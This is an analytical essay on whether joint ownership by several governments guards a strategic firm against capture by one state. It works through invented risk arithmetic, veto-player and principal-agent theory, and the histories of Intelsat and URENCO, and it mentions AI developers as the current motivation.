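# Shared control by several states as a guard against one government seizing a strategic firm

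## How shared control could prevent a seizure, and how it could fail

Governments own or supervise many of the firms they regard as strategic, from arms makers and uranium enrichers to satellite operators and payment networks. Usually one government does this alone, but in a few cases several have done it together. Well over a hundred states came to own the satellite network Intelsat. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the uranium enrichment company URENCO, and France, Germany and Spain all hold shares in the aircraft maker Airbus. The history of these bodies is only indirect evidence on whether shared control makes it harder for one state's leaders to take over a firm, because the founders were concerned with Cold War diplomacy, the spread of nuclear weapons and industrial policy instead.

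A government with shares in a firm, or with a regulator's powers over it, can restrain managers who would misuse it. But the next person or party to hold executive power inherits the same authority. A government that can dismiss a chief executive for endangering the public can, in practice, also dismiss one for refusing to help in an election campaign. Capture by one government means that the leaders of one state gain control of a firm's decisions, assets or technology and use them for their own ends, against the firm's rules or its other owners. Sharing control among several governments might be safer, because a bad leader in one capital would still face decent ones in the others. This possibility is now relevant to companies that develop advanced AI, partly because the US government has shown interest in owning shares in them.

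### Four routes to control

Whether shared control prevents a seizure depends on how a government attempts it, and the most obvious route is through votes. A firm's charter, or the treaty behind it, sets how many votes each partner state (one that shares in ownership or supervision) has and what share of the votes a decision needs. Under weighted voting, partners have different numbers of votes, usually in line with how much they have invested or how much they use the service. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, uses weighted voting; *Master or Servant?* (Copelovitch 2008) put the US share at 17.4%, the largest of any member. A state with more than half the votes controls every decision that needs a simple majority. Founders can guard against that by requiring a supermajority, which is a share above one half, such as two thirds, or by giving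 each partner a veto, the power to stop a decision by refusing consent. A veto does not let its holder run the firm, but the holder can block things the others need and use that to bargain.

A government can also gain control through appointments. Shareholders vote on relatively few decisions, and directors and executives make the rest. A state with a minority of the votes may still have the right to name the chair or chief executive, perhaps under a shareholder pact (a contract among owners on how they will vote, appoint directors and sell shares). If these appointees owe their careers to the incumbent, the incumbent may be able to control the firm without winning a shareholder vote.

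Votes and board seats do little to restrain a government that can send the police. A host state is any state where the firm has its headquarters, plants, data or staff, so a firm may have several. Even if a host owns no shares, its parliament can change the law that governs the firm, its courts can order the firm to hand over records, its officers can enter the building, and its prosecutors can charge employees who resist.

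A government has outside leverage over a firm when it controls the firm's market, suppliers or technology, even if the firm is not in its territory. For example, a state that licenses an essential component can demand changes by threatening to withdraw the licence.

Shared ownership directly affects votes and appointments, because the other owners can vote down a resolution or refuse a nominee. It does not directly affect host-state law and force, or outside leverage. It may have an indirect effect, since an incumbent who seizes a plant partly owned by an ally starts a dispute with the ally as well as the firm. The strength of that deterrent depends on who the ally is and what it can do in return.

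### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that three states own a firm equally, and that over some period each has a 10% chance of getting an incumbent who would seize the firm if able to. Suppose also that the three chances are independent. (All the numbers here are invented. They show how the risk moves with the rules and are no guide to its real size.)

If a seizure needs the votes of all three states, all three must have such an incumbent at once, and the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two votes are enough, the risk is the chance that exactly two states have such an incumbent (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%) plus the chance that all three do (0.1%), which makes 2.8%. Both figures are well below the 10% risk with a single owner.

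If the headquarters, plant and staff are all in one state, and that state's police can act without anyone else's approval, the risk from the host is 10% however the votes are divided. Under the two-of-three rule, the total risk is 10.9%, slightly higher than with a single owner, because the other two states could also combine to outvote a host that would not seize the firm.

Spreading the firm's assets across three states can backfire if taking any one site is enough, for instance because each holds a full copy of a secret design. The firm is then safe only when all three incumbents are decent. If each has a 90% chance of being decent, the risk of seizure is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Spreading works better when each site performs one step of a process and is useless without the others. A captor then needs all three sites, and the risk falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%.

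Independence is the weakest assumption. The same war, slump or political movement can bring similar leaders to power in neighbouring countries, and a powerful ally can put pressure on all its partners at once. Suppose that 30% of the time there is a 10% chance that all three states have an incumbent who would seize the firm, and otherwise none does. The rest of the time the states are independent, as before. The unanimity figure then rises from 0.1% to about 3.1% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.1%), and the other figures can be recalculated in the same way.

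| What a seizure requires | Risk if the states are independent | Risk if they share one fate 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of all three states | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Votes of two states out of three | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| The only host state, acting alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three sites, one in each state | 27.1% | 22.0% |

Once this shared risk is counted, requiring unanimity is about three times safer than having a single owner, rather than a hundred times. Adding more partners of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 3%, so the choice of partners starts to matter more than their number. Supporters of a multinational AI project have claimed that coalitions of democracies resist authoritarianism, which partly assumes that the members will seldom turn authoritarian together.

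Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a change can be made. Suppose three players are placed on a line according to what they want, and the two at the ends already have vetoes. Giving the middle player a veto makes no difference, because the middle player will also prefer any change that both of the others prefer to the present position. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A partner state whose interests lie between those of two states that already hold vetoes therefore adds very little protection.

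Vetoes also stop good decisions. If each of three partners independently objects to a sound decision 20% of the time, because of cost, pride or domestic politics, all three agree only 51.2% of the time (0.8³). A unanimity rule therefore blocks the decision the other 48.8% of the time. The result is deadlock, in which no option gets the required consent and either the existing position continues or the firm stalls.

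According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, the prevailing view in political science assumes that a system with more veto players is better at keeping to a policy and worse at adapting it. In the example, this trade-off appears only at unanimity. A two-of-three rule reduces the risk of seizure and blocks 10.4% of sound decisions, compared with the 20% that a single owner with the same habits would block. Moving from two-of-three to unanimity reduces the risk of seizure by less than two further percentage points, if the states sometimes share a fate, and raises the share of sound decisions blocked by 38 points. That might be acceptable for a plant that could make bomb material, but it could ruin a manufacturer that has to launch products on time. Founders can mix the rules, keeping unanimity for the few decisions that would amount to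 capture.

### Why several owners may restrain one another

The example assumes that whether an incumbent seizes the firm depends only on whether its intentions are good or bad. Economists have also studied merely selfish owners, who respond to what an abuse would cost them. *The balance of power in closely held corporations* (Bennedsen and Wolfenzon, 2000) models a firm whose shares have no resale market, so unhappy owners cannot sell. The founder decides how to divide the shares, and whoever controls the firm can divert part of its value at the other owners' expense. If the founder leaves nobody with enough votes to control the firm alone, some owners must form a coalition. Because the coalition owns more of the firm than any one member does, it bears more of the loss from its own abuses and commits fewer of them than a member in sole control would.

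In another invented example, three owners each hold a third of a firm's shares, and anyone who diverts €100 million from the firm receives only €50 million because the rest is wasted. An owner who controlled the firm alone, perhaps through extra votes, would divert the money, losing €33 million as a shareholder but gaining €50 million. A coalition of two would not, because it would lose €67 million to gain the same €50 million.

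More owners are not always better. A bare majority holds two thirds of the shares with three equal owners, three fifths with five, and barely more than half with 21, so the coalition bears less of the damage as the number of owners grows. *The Balance of Power in Close Corporations* (1998), an earlier version of the paper, found that once a firm has several large shareholders, adding more lowers its efficiency.

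Company accounts give the idea some support. In *Governance Problems in Close Corporations*, Nagar, Petroni and Wolfenzon compared small American companies that had minority shareholders and one owner with at least half the shares to companies where no owner held that much. In Federal Reserve survey data on about 2,700 small businesses, the companies without a controlling owner earned up to 14 percentage points more on their assets each year (before interest, tax and depreciation), where the average was 47%. Among 51 insurers, the gap was 4 points. Shares in such companies rarely change hands, so it is less likely that high earnings led to the shared ownership. The effect also appeared only in the older firms, where present conditions are least likely to have shaped the original division of shares.

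Governments are very different from the small businesses in the survey. The median company had assets of $375,000, and its shareholders did not command police forces as governments do. The model also depends on owners caring about lost profit, but an incumbent who wants a firm's data, or its power to cut off an enemy, may not care about dividends. The only remaining protection would then be the need for other people's consent. Nagar and colleagues describe a second model, by Gomes and Novaes, that relies on this need. In it, disagreement among the controlling owners produces deadlock, which prevents them from harming the minority.

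### What deadlock preserves

However, deadlock protects whatever is already in place, which may not deserve protecting. The best-known account of this problem is *The Joint-Decision Trap*, by the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988). Scharpf wanted to explain why the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, neither made much progress nor fell apart. He concluded that this was because member governments took the central decisions themselves and had to agree unanimously, or nearly so.

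Unanimity is fairly harmless in a one-off negotiation, because any party can refuse a deal that would leave it worse off and remain free to act alone. In a continuing arrangement that members cannot easily leave, the existing common policy stays in force when talks fail. As circumstances change, the policy becomes less suitable, but a single member who still profits from it can block any change. Scharpf's main European example was the common agricultural policy, which held food prices far above world levels and produced huge surpluses. Even the makeshift changes of 1984 required both the threat of British exit and the policy's looming bankruptcy. A government can sometimes buy the consent it needs. In West Germany, the federal government depended on the agreement of the regional governments, the *Länder*, and repeatedly paid for it; the federal share of total public revenue fell from 53%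 in 1970 to 48% in 1983.

Governments in this position rarely give up the veto that causes the trouble. Those with the power to change the arrangement all prefer it, poor as it is, to either handing control to the centre or breaking up, so small reforms never free them from it. Scharpf thought this trap was unlikely where members can leave easily, where a majority could overrule holdouts as a last resort, or where one member dominates, as Prussia did in Bismarck's Germany. He thought the same logic might plausibly apply to joint ventures, among other things.

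A dominant partner can break deadlocks, but it is also the government best placed to capture the firm. Majority voting looks like a less dangerous way to break them, and Scharpf was too pessimistic about it in 1988, when he expected that formally relaxing the unanimity rule might make little difference in practice. Tsebelis recounts that after the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified-majority voting (a supermajority rule) for many decisions, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and the member states completed the single market within five years.

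Tsebelis also remarks that whether one should welcome policy stability depends on whether one likes the status quo, and calls this a tautology that people often ignore. Before a seizure, the need for everyone's consent stops an incumbent from changing the firm's charter alone, but after a seizure it protects the captor's control. For example, a government might get a loyalist appointed chief executive by ordinary means and only later begin to misuse the firm. If dismissal requires unanimity, that government can keep the loyalist in the job by vetoing it. A fixed term would help, because the chief executive would then leave unless the partners agreed to a reappointment, although an empty post brings its own problems.

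### Managers with several masters

Owners who cannot agree also tend to supervise badly. Political scientists call those who delegate a task principals and whoever carries it out their agent. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, defines a principal as a party that grants authority to an agent and can take it back. It defines "slack" as independent action by the agent that the principal does not want, either making too little effort or steering policy toward the agent's own preferences. The study examines international organisations and concludes that effective delegation is not inherently harder for states to design than for domestic principals.

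Disagreement among the principals makes slack worse. If one principal wants more lending and another wants less, the agent can play them off against each other, or do as it pleases while they argue. Copelovitch tested this on 197 loans that the IMF made to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003. The five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France) controlled the Fund's board in practice. The extent of their agreement helped to explain the size and terms of loans to borrowers that mattered a great deal to them. The staff had more influence over loans to borrowers that mattered less. The United States had the most votes but did not run the Fund alone, which gives some support to the idea that weighted voting can contain a leading partner, at least when several others also have substantial voting power.

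Supervision also takes money and effort, and an owner with a small share gets only a small share of the benefit, so each owner is tempted to leave the work to the others. In *Multiple principals, multiple problems*, Voorn, van Genugten and van Thiel (2019) reviewed research on public services that several authorities run together. They found such free-riding, along with duplicated monitoring, lobbying by individual principals and greater autonomy for the agents. *Dealing with multiple principals in at arm's length organizations* also found free-riding and duplication in six Dutch companies, each owned by several municipalities, and examined the coordination mechanisms used there to overcome such problems.

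When several bodies share oversight, a rival overseer can gain influence instead of the managers. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) examined how Congress and the president compete for influence over US government agencies, some of which answer to many congressional committees. For example, 108 committees and subcommittees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security. The researchers surveyed federal executives in 2007 and 2008 and received replies from 2,225 of them, in 128 agencies and bureaus. The more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence Congress had over it relative to the White House. Committees must coordinate, they disagree, and each can leave the work to others, while a president can take a single position.

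The study relies on executives' own impressions from a time when one party held Congress and the other the presidency. It also covers domestic agencies, not multinational firms. Still, the parallel is worrying because a council of partner states resembles the committees, and a host government with its own police and a single chain of command resembles the president. Divided supervision could help the government that the partners meant to restrain.

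Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that bureaucracies and courts are more independent in political systems where policy is hard to change. The same may hold for firms, since managers whom no single owner can punish are well placed to refuse an incumbent's demands. But they are also well placed to enrich themselves, or to oblige whichever government's police can most easily reach them. Voorn and colleagues tentatively suggest placing one elected supervisor between the owners and the organisation. Such a supervisor would probably watch the managers more closely than a quarrelling council does, but a government trying to capture the firm would then have one post to target instead of several.

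## Intelsat: a satellite network owned by many states and led by one

The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private American company, managed the satellite organisation Intelsat for its first fifteen years, and most of Intelsat's owners could not dismiss it. COMSAT was also the largest owner and represented the United States. Governments had founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a worldwide network of communications satellites, which would carry telephone calls and television between countries. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until 2001, when it became a private company.

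No other state had nearly as much power over the early Intelsat as the United States, which held most of the votes, supplied the manager and had the only rockets available to the members. If shared control could restrain a partner this strong, it should work in easier cases too.

### Why the United States shared the system

The United States could have built the satellites without partners. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, the Americans had a substantial technical lead, and COMSAT's first share sale was oversubscribed and raised $200 million. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the treaty existed. The allies had not pressed for a joint system, and Washington committed itself to one without consulting them and without a serious plan for how it would work.

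The main motive was rivalry with the Soviet Union. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. In a report, Lyndon Johnson proposed a moon landing and a global satellite system. Officials hoped that satellites serving poor countries would spread American culture there and draw those countries away from both communism and their former colonial rulers. Imposing the network on them would have undermined that aim. The United States also needed some foreign consent. Other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and an international body in which each nation had one vote allocated radio frequencies.

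Washington also wanted to forestall AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States. In 1960 AT&T told the American regulator that it planned its own satellite system. The satellites would have flown at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so the system would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations. Most traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone else. The armed forces preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can work with simple, portable stations.

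American officials disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected legislation to take longer. The State Department wanted public ownership for the sake of foreign negotiations, and the Justice Department worried about monopoly. Congress compromised in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. COMSAT came into being on 1 February 1963, with a mandate to establish a global system with organisations in other countries (COMSAT, 1978). Telephone and telegraph carriers received half the shares and the general public the other half. Each group had six of the fifteen directors, and the US president appointed the remaining three.

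COMSAT was by law not to be "an agency or establishment of the United States", a provision Judge MacKinnon quoted when writing for an American appeals court. But Congress, the president and several departments had overseen or regulated it from the start, according to a company's filing at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator. COMSAT's private status would therefore have given foreign partners little protection from an American incumbent who wanted to use the company.

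### The voting rules of 1964

The United States kept the negotiations small and avoided the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to demand one vote per nation. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, and the Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

The resulting treaty set up an Interim Communications Satellite Committee, in which each member had as many votes as its percentage share of the investment. These shares reflected forecasts of international telephone traffic. The forecasts also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. A member needed a share of at least 1.5 percent for its own seat on the committee, but smaller members could combine their shares to qualify for a joint seat.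 Sweden, Norway and Denmark together had exactly 1.5 percent.

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the correct figure is 61.0%, as listed at the end of the official British edition of the treaty, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The nineteen quotas listed there add up to exactly 100 only if the American one is 61.0. The treaty also capped the combined original quotas of all later members at 17%, with everyone's share reduced in proportion to make room. The founders would therefore always keep at least 83% of their original votes. For the United States that meant at least 50.6% (61 × 0.83), which fits the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports. If the United States had started from 60.1%, its share could have fallen to 49.9%, and it would have lost its majority.

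| Members | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary business, so COMSAT could pass or block any ordinary decision alone. The allies could resist only by staying away. For a meeting to go ahead, the members present had to hold at least 8.5 more votes in total than the largest member, so a boycott could stop one only if almost all the allies joined.

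The committee's ordinary business included deciding which ground stations could use the satellites. The United States needed allied votes to set general standards for stations, but not to approve or refuse a particular one. On paper, it could therefore have shut out a single country, although the treaty's preamble called for access without discrimination. Forethought mentions no case in which it did so.

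Fourteen kinds of decision needed allied support, including the choice of satellites, the budget, launches, contracts above $500,000, the charges to users and COMSAT's own fee as manager. Each needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The United States still had a veto, because the other founders held only 39 votes in total, but to pass a measure of this kind it had to win at least 12.5 of those 39. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply 8.5, so at least four had to come from Europe.

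To block such a decision, the allies had to withhold more than 26.5 votes, and none of them had close to that many alone. Britain, France and West Germany together had only 20.6. Canada and Australia could bring the total to 27.1. Without those two, the three needed Italy, Switzerland, Belgium and Spain to reach 27.0 with European votes alone.

On some of these matters, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them, so the United States could then go ahead with their support even if every European state objected. The match is so exact that the negotiators probably chose the number for this purpose. As newcomers joined, however, the three countries' combined votes would shrink towards 7.1 while the requirement stayed at 8.5, so the United States would also need a small number of votes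 from other members.

The lower requirement also covered fewer decisions than Forethought's summary suggests. It applied to decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches only during the first two stages of the network, up to the basic global coverage planned for late 1967. Decisions on later generations of satellites still needed the full 12.5 votes, as did any decision on COMSAT's fee, at any stage.

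### COMSAT as manager

The treaty named COMSAT as manager and gave the committee no power to replace it. COMSAT drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, selected most contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. It had to follow the committee's policies, but it also held most of the committee's votes. The other owners had more reason to worry that COMSAT would serve one owner too faithfully than that it would exploit disagreements among the owners, which is the usual concern in studies of delegation.

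COMSAT had also made some of the early choices before the allies could vote. Each ally's first payment went partly towards what COMSAT had already spent, and the committee had to honour the contracts that COMSAT had signed before the treaty opened for signature. In return, members could use inventions from jointly funded contracts in Intelsat's satellites without paying royalties. When bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, COMSAT was supposed to spread the work among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas.

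The United States had the most outside leverage in rockets, which these rules on sharing inventions did not cover. According to Forethought's timeline, a 1965 presidential memorandum prohibited the launch of non-Intelsat communications satellites in the United States. Europe had no launcher of its own until Ariane in 1979. A dissatisfied ally could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, but it would have struggled to launch a competing satellite without American help.

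Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The members may have generally agreed, but unanimity is also what one would expect if one member dominated. An ally that knew COMSAT could win an ordinary vote had little to gain by opposing it, and might need COMSAT's goodwill when the next contract came up. Unanimity could equally hide allied influence, because COMSAT needed outside votes on the fourteen listed matters and so had a reason to soften a proposal before the meeting. The proposals COMSAT changed or abandoned would therefore be more informative than the votes.

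The United States pushed for geostationary satellites and got them, which gives some support to the view that it dominated Intelsat, though its allies might have chosen them anyway. Still, the United States needed far less support in the early Intelsat, where a few small shareholders were enough for it to get its way, than it does in the International Monetary Fund, where it needs several other big ones.

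### Why the United States accepted a smaller share

The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 treaty required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position. The American negotiators had expected to make promises about the later agreement in exchange for early control, and they tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The US Delegation's *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967) shows that the Americans were preparing for the talks more than a year before the report was due.

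The conference opened in February 1969. A compromise from Japan and Australia revived it the following year, and governments agreed the text in May 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973, three years later than planned. The definitive agreement of Intelsat (1971) divided power among three bodies:

- The Assembly of Parties consisted of the member states, with one vote each. It needed a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. It could amend the treaty, but on policy it could mostly only make recommendations.
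- The Meeting of Signatories brought together the members' telecommunications organisations (or the states themselves, if they had not designated one). It set general rules on ground stations, capacity and charges. Forethought describes its voting as weighted by use, but the treaty gave each signatory one vote and again required two thirds.
- The Board of Governors ran the system. It had about twenty governors for the largest investors, or for groups of investors, and up to five more for regional groups of small ones.

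The Board kept weighted voting. A governor's votes depended mainly on how much international traffic the members represented by that governor sent over the network. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the other governors divided any excess equally.

If the Board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. To pass a decision the first way, the United States, at the 40% cap, needed at least three other governors with another 26.7% of the votes, more than twice the extra share it had previously needed on the most important matters.

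The United States' veto also became weaker. It could block the first route alone, because the others had only 60%. But on a Board of 25, any 22 governors could use the second route to overrule the United States and two allies. To be sure of stopping a decision, it needed three other governors on its side. Under the new rules, it lost the powers it had in 1964 to pass ordinary business and veto everything else on its own.

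COMSAT lost its management role more slowly, staying on under a six-year contract. At first a Secretary General handled the accounts and other administration, but the treaty expressly denied the Secretary General any supervisory role over COMSAT, allowing only observation of its major contract negotiations. By the end of 1976 a Director General had to take charge of all management and begin supervising COMSAT, whose contract ran out in early 1979.

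The Board appointed the Director General, subject to the Assembly's confirmation, and could dismiss the Director General for cause on its own authority. Under the Board's voting rules, no single state could block the dismissal of a loyalist, which is a clear improvement on a body that needs unanimity to remove its chief executive.

The promise of new negotiations only partly explains why the United States gave up so much, because it obliged Washington to hold talks but not to accept their result. The 1964 agreement stayed in force until something replaced it, and it listed making the interim arrangements permanent as one option for the talks. To take effect, the new treaty needed members who held two thirds of the old quotas, a share they could not reach without the United States. If the talks had failed, the Americans would have kept their majority.

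Forethought suggests that the United States agreed to share power because it cared most about the early decisions. By the time of the new treaty, it already had global coverage and the kind of satellite it wanted. Refusing to share power might also have damaged the project's propaganda value, especially since the Soviet Union had proposed a rival, Intersputnik, in 1968. The United States also kept some advantages, including six more years of management by COMSAT and a headquarters in Washington.

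So the promise probably determined when the United States had to bargain and made a concession harder to avoid, but it worked because American interests had changed. If the United States had wanted to keep control, the same promise could have led to years of talks with no result. A clause ending the American majority on a fixed date would have given the allies much stronger protection.

### A fraud at the top

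The new management system soon had a serious failure. Richard Colino, who became Director General in the 1980s, had long known the industry. In *Interview with Richard Colino* (Seavey 1985), part of an oral history of COMSAT, he recalled working at the FCC before the 1962 Act and discussed his early days at COMSAT. Time's *The Mysterious Fall of a Star* reported that his salary at Intelsat was about $250,000 a year, and that he also had a chauffeur-driven car and a housing allowance of about $40,000.

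Intelsat dismissed Colino after evidence of fraud emerged, and Dean Burch had succeeded him by May 1987 (Quello 1987). Colino and two associates pleaded guilty. Tech Monitor reported that the fraud involved building contracts and amounted to $5 million, and that Intelsat was suing Colino for $50 million. Jose Alegrett, formerly the second most senior official, also pleaded guilty to conspiracy, in his case to defraud Intelsat of $4.8 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Executive in Satellite Group Admits Fraud Plan*.

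Intelsat had 115 member countries by then, and most had little reason to pay for close supervision. A member with a share of 0.05%, the smallest the treaty mentions, bore $2,500 of a $5 million loss. Even a 5% owner lost only $250,000, about one year of Colino's salary. The two most senior officials were both involved, so neither acted as a check on the other.

The fraud fits the idea that firms with many owners are poorly supervised, but it is weak evidence because executives also defraud firms with one owner. COMSAT had far more at stake than most members and years of experience running the system, but it did not prevent the fraud. Once the owners knew, they removed Colino and sued him, so in that respect the voting rules worked, although late.

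American courts convicted the two men. Intelsat's leaders lived and worked in Washington, and the treaty promised immunity only for official acts. In this case, the host state's power to prosecute them helped the other owners, but an American administration trying to intimidate an honest Director General could have used the same prosecutors.

The United States also remained influential in appointments. When Burch died in 1991, the four nominees to succeed him were COMSAT's chairman, Irving Goldstein, and candidates from Australia, Britain and Indonesia, as the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991) reported. COMSAT could still supply a candidate for the top post twelve years after it had lost the management of Intelsat, though a career at the company does not prove that someone would favour Washington.

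### American pressure from outside

The United States put more pressure on Intelsat through the American market than through the Board. The 1971 treaty allowed members to set up separate international systems if they first consulted Intelsat about technical compatibility and about whether the new system would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". The Assembly had six months to respond and could only make recommendations, so the other owners could not vote to stop a member that ignored them.

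According to Forethought's timeline, American companies applied to compete with Intelsat in 1983, and President Reagan approved competition the following year. This reversed the policy of the 1960s, when the US government wanted a single global system and restricted the launch of others. The decision also went against the commercial interests of COMSAT, the American shareholder, because competition threatened the value of its investment.

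The other owners cooperated. COMSAT's staff newsletter article *PanAmSat Coordination Moves Ahead* describes how Intelsat handled a later American rival. Intelsat's executive staff and technical committee approved the data on PanAmSat's proposed system. The Board then recommended coordination with five of PanAmSat's transponders, the satellite devices that relay signals, and passed the matter to the Assembly.

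All of this exposed the other states' investment to a risk that they could not remove by voting. It did not amount to capture, because the American government did not take over Intelsat's decisions. It may even have been good policy, since competition brought prices down.

Congress applied more direct pressure in 2000 with the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications (ORBIT) Act. It used access to the American market to press Intelsat to privatise on terms set by Congress. According to the same FCC filing, one of these terms was a public sale of shares to dilute the existing holdings.

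The United States could not have imposed privatisation by vote, because a minority of members could have blocked the necessary treaty amendment. An amendment needed a two-thirds vote in the Assembly, then approval from either two thirds of the member states, holding two thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states regardless of investment. With Intelsat's 121 members in 1991, this meant 81 or 103 states.

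It is hard to tell how much the threat contributed to their agreement. Intelsat had been losing telephone traffic to undersea fibre-optic cables since the first one crossed the Atlantic in 1988, and it faced competition from regional satellite systems. In 1998 it had already transferred five satellites to New Skies, a new Dutch company meant to compete with it. Forethought attributes privatisation largely to a loss of support among rich countries. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in those countries, and its rules against price discrimination meant that poor countries got the same cuts. With the Cold War over, the United States had less interest in providing cheap service to win friends.

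The ORBIT Act therefore probably affected the timing and terms of privatisation more than the decision itself. In 2001 Intelsat became a private company, incorporated in Bermuda. The 40% cap did not limit American influence over the privatisation, because the threat came from American law and the size of the American market. The same law would have had little effect if a member with a small market had passed it.

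## URENCO and Eurodif: two ways of sharing uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium in gas form so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle richer in uranium-235.

Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235 and nuclear weapons need about 90%, but the same kind of machine can produce both. Uranium is enriched before it is made into fuel (World Nuclear News, *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth*, 2026), so a country that runs ordinary reactors but cannot enrich uranium depends on one that can. In the early 1970s the United States supplied almost all the enriched uranium on the Western market. European governments wanted their own sources and set up two. Britain,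 the Netherlands and West Germany pooled their work on centrifuges in URENCO in 1970, and France led a second group, Eurodif, from 1973. No URENCO partner had a share close to the majority that the United States held in the early Intelsat. In Eurodif, France had the largest share and the only plant.

### Two layers of control at URENCO

URENCO is an English company with its registered office in London. According to URENCO's *Governance*, the British and Dutch states each ultimately hold a third of the shares. Two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, hold the last third equally through a holding company. A board runs the business and answers to these shareholders. The company has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, and another in New Mexico. Each partner country therefore hosts a plant, as does the United States, which owns no shares.

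A Joint Committee made up only of government representatives oversees URENCO. The three founding governments created it in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970 and officially published in Britain as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971). Under Article II, each government has one representative with one vote, the chair rotates every year, and every decision must be unanimous. The Committee stays out of daily operations, but it can issue directives that the company must carry out. Germany's position is unusual because its government can veto a uranium export in the Committee but has no vote at a shareholders' meeting.

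The Committee's veto covers a specific list of decisions:

| Decision | Do all three governments have to agree? | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting uranium or equipment outside the three countries | Yes | II(5)(d) |
| Sending the technology abroad or licensing its use there | Yes | II(5)(d) |
| Changing the company's founding documents or who takes part in it | Yes | II(5)(e) |
| Choosing the site of a major new URENCO plant | Yes | II(5)(f) |
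| Settling questions about secrecy and security rules | Yes | II(5)(b) |
| Filling an order from a customer in a partner state | Not listed | III(1)(b) |
| Using centrifuges at home for non-commercial purposes | Not listed | None |

The treaty also contains several prohibitions:

- Article III bars each partner from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the joint company. A partner that wants to start new commercial research must first offer it to the company, which has four months to accept.
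- Article IV bars each partner from using information it received under the treaty for anything other than the collaboration, unless the partners agree otherwise.
- Article VI bars the partners from helping any state without nuclear weapons to get them. It counts a state as having them only if it had exploded one before 1967, so the Netherlands and Germany may not use the technology for weapons of their own, but this rule does not restrict Britain. A second rule bars the company itself from producing weapons-grade uranium for bombs, in any of the three countries.
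- Article VII requires safeguards, which are inspections and accounts meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

Any partner has been able to leave on a year's notice since 1981, ten years after the treaty took effect. None had done so, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*). Scharpf expected deadlock to do less harm where members can leave easily, and the partners also kept deadlock out of most commercial decisions by leaving them to the board. The company has grown under these rules. It had nearly 30% of the world market in 2012, and URENCO (2026) reported an order book of €27.3 billion at the end of June 2026, up 28% since the start of the year, although revenue for the half-year fell from €830 million to €645 million.

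### Treaties with the United States and France

Each time URENCO wanted to take its technology to a new country, the three governments negotiated another treaty. The Treaty of Washington, signed in July 1992 and reproduced in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), set up a framework for a joint venture in the United States and allowed URENCO to transfer classified information for a plant there. A plant in New Mexico began operating in 2010.

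The 2005 Treaty of Cardiff brought France into the arrangement. URENCO moved its centrifuge technology into a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and sold half of it to the French nuclear firm Areva, whose successor is Orano. ETC designs and makes the centrifuges, while URENCO and Orano use them in competing plants. The UK government's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007) contains the treaty's terms. A committee of the four governments supervises ETC, again by unanimous vote, and must approve the sites of its factories and any change in who controls it.

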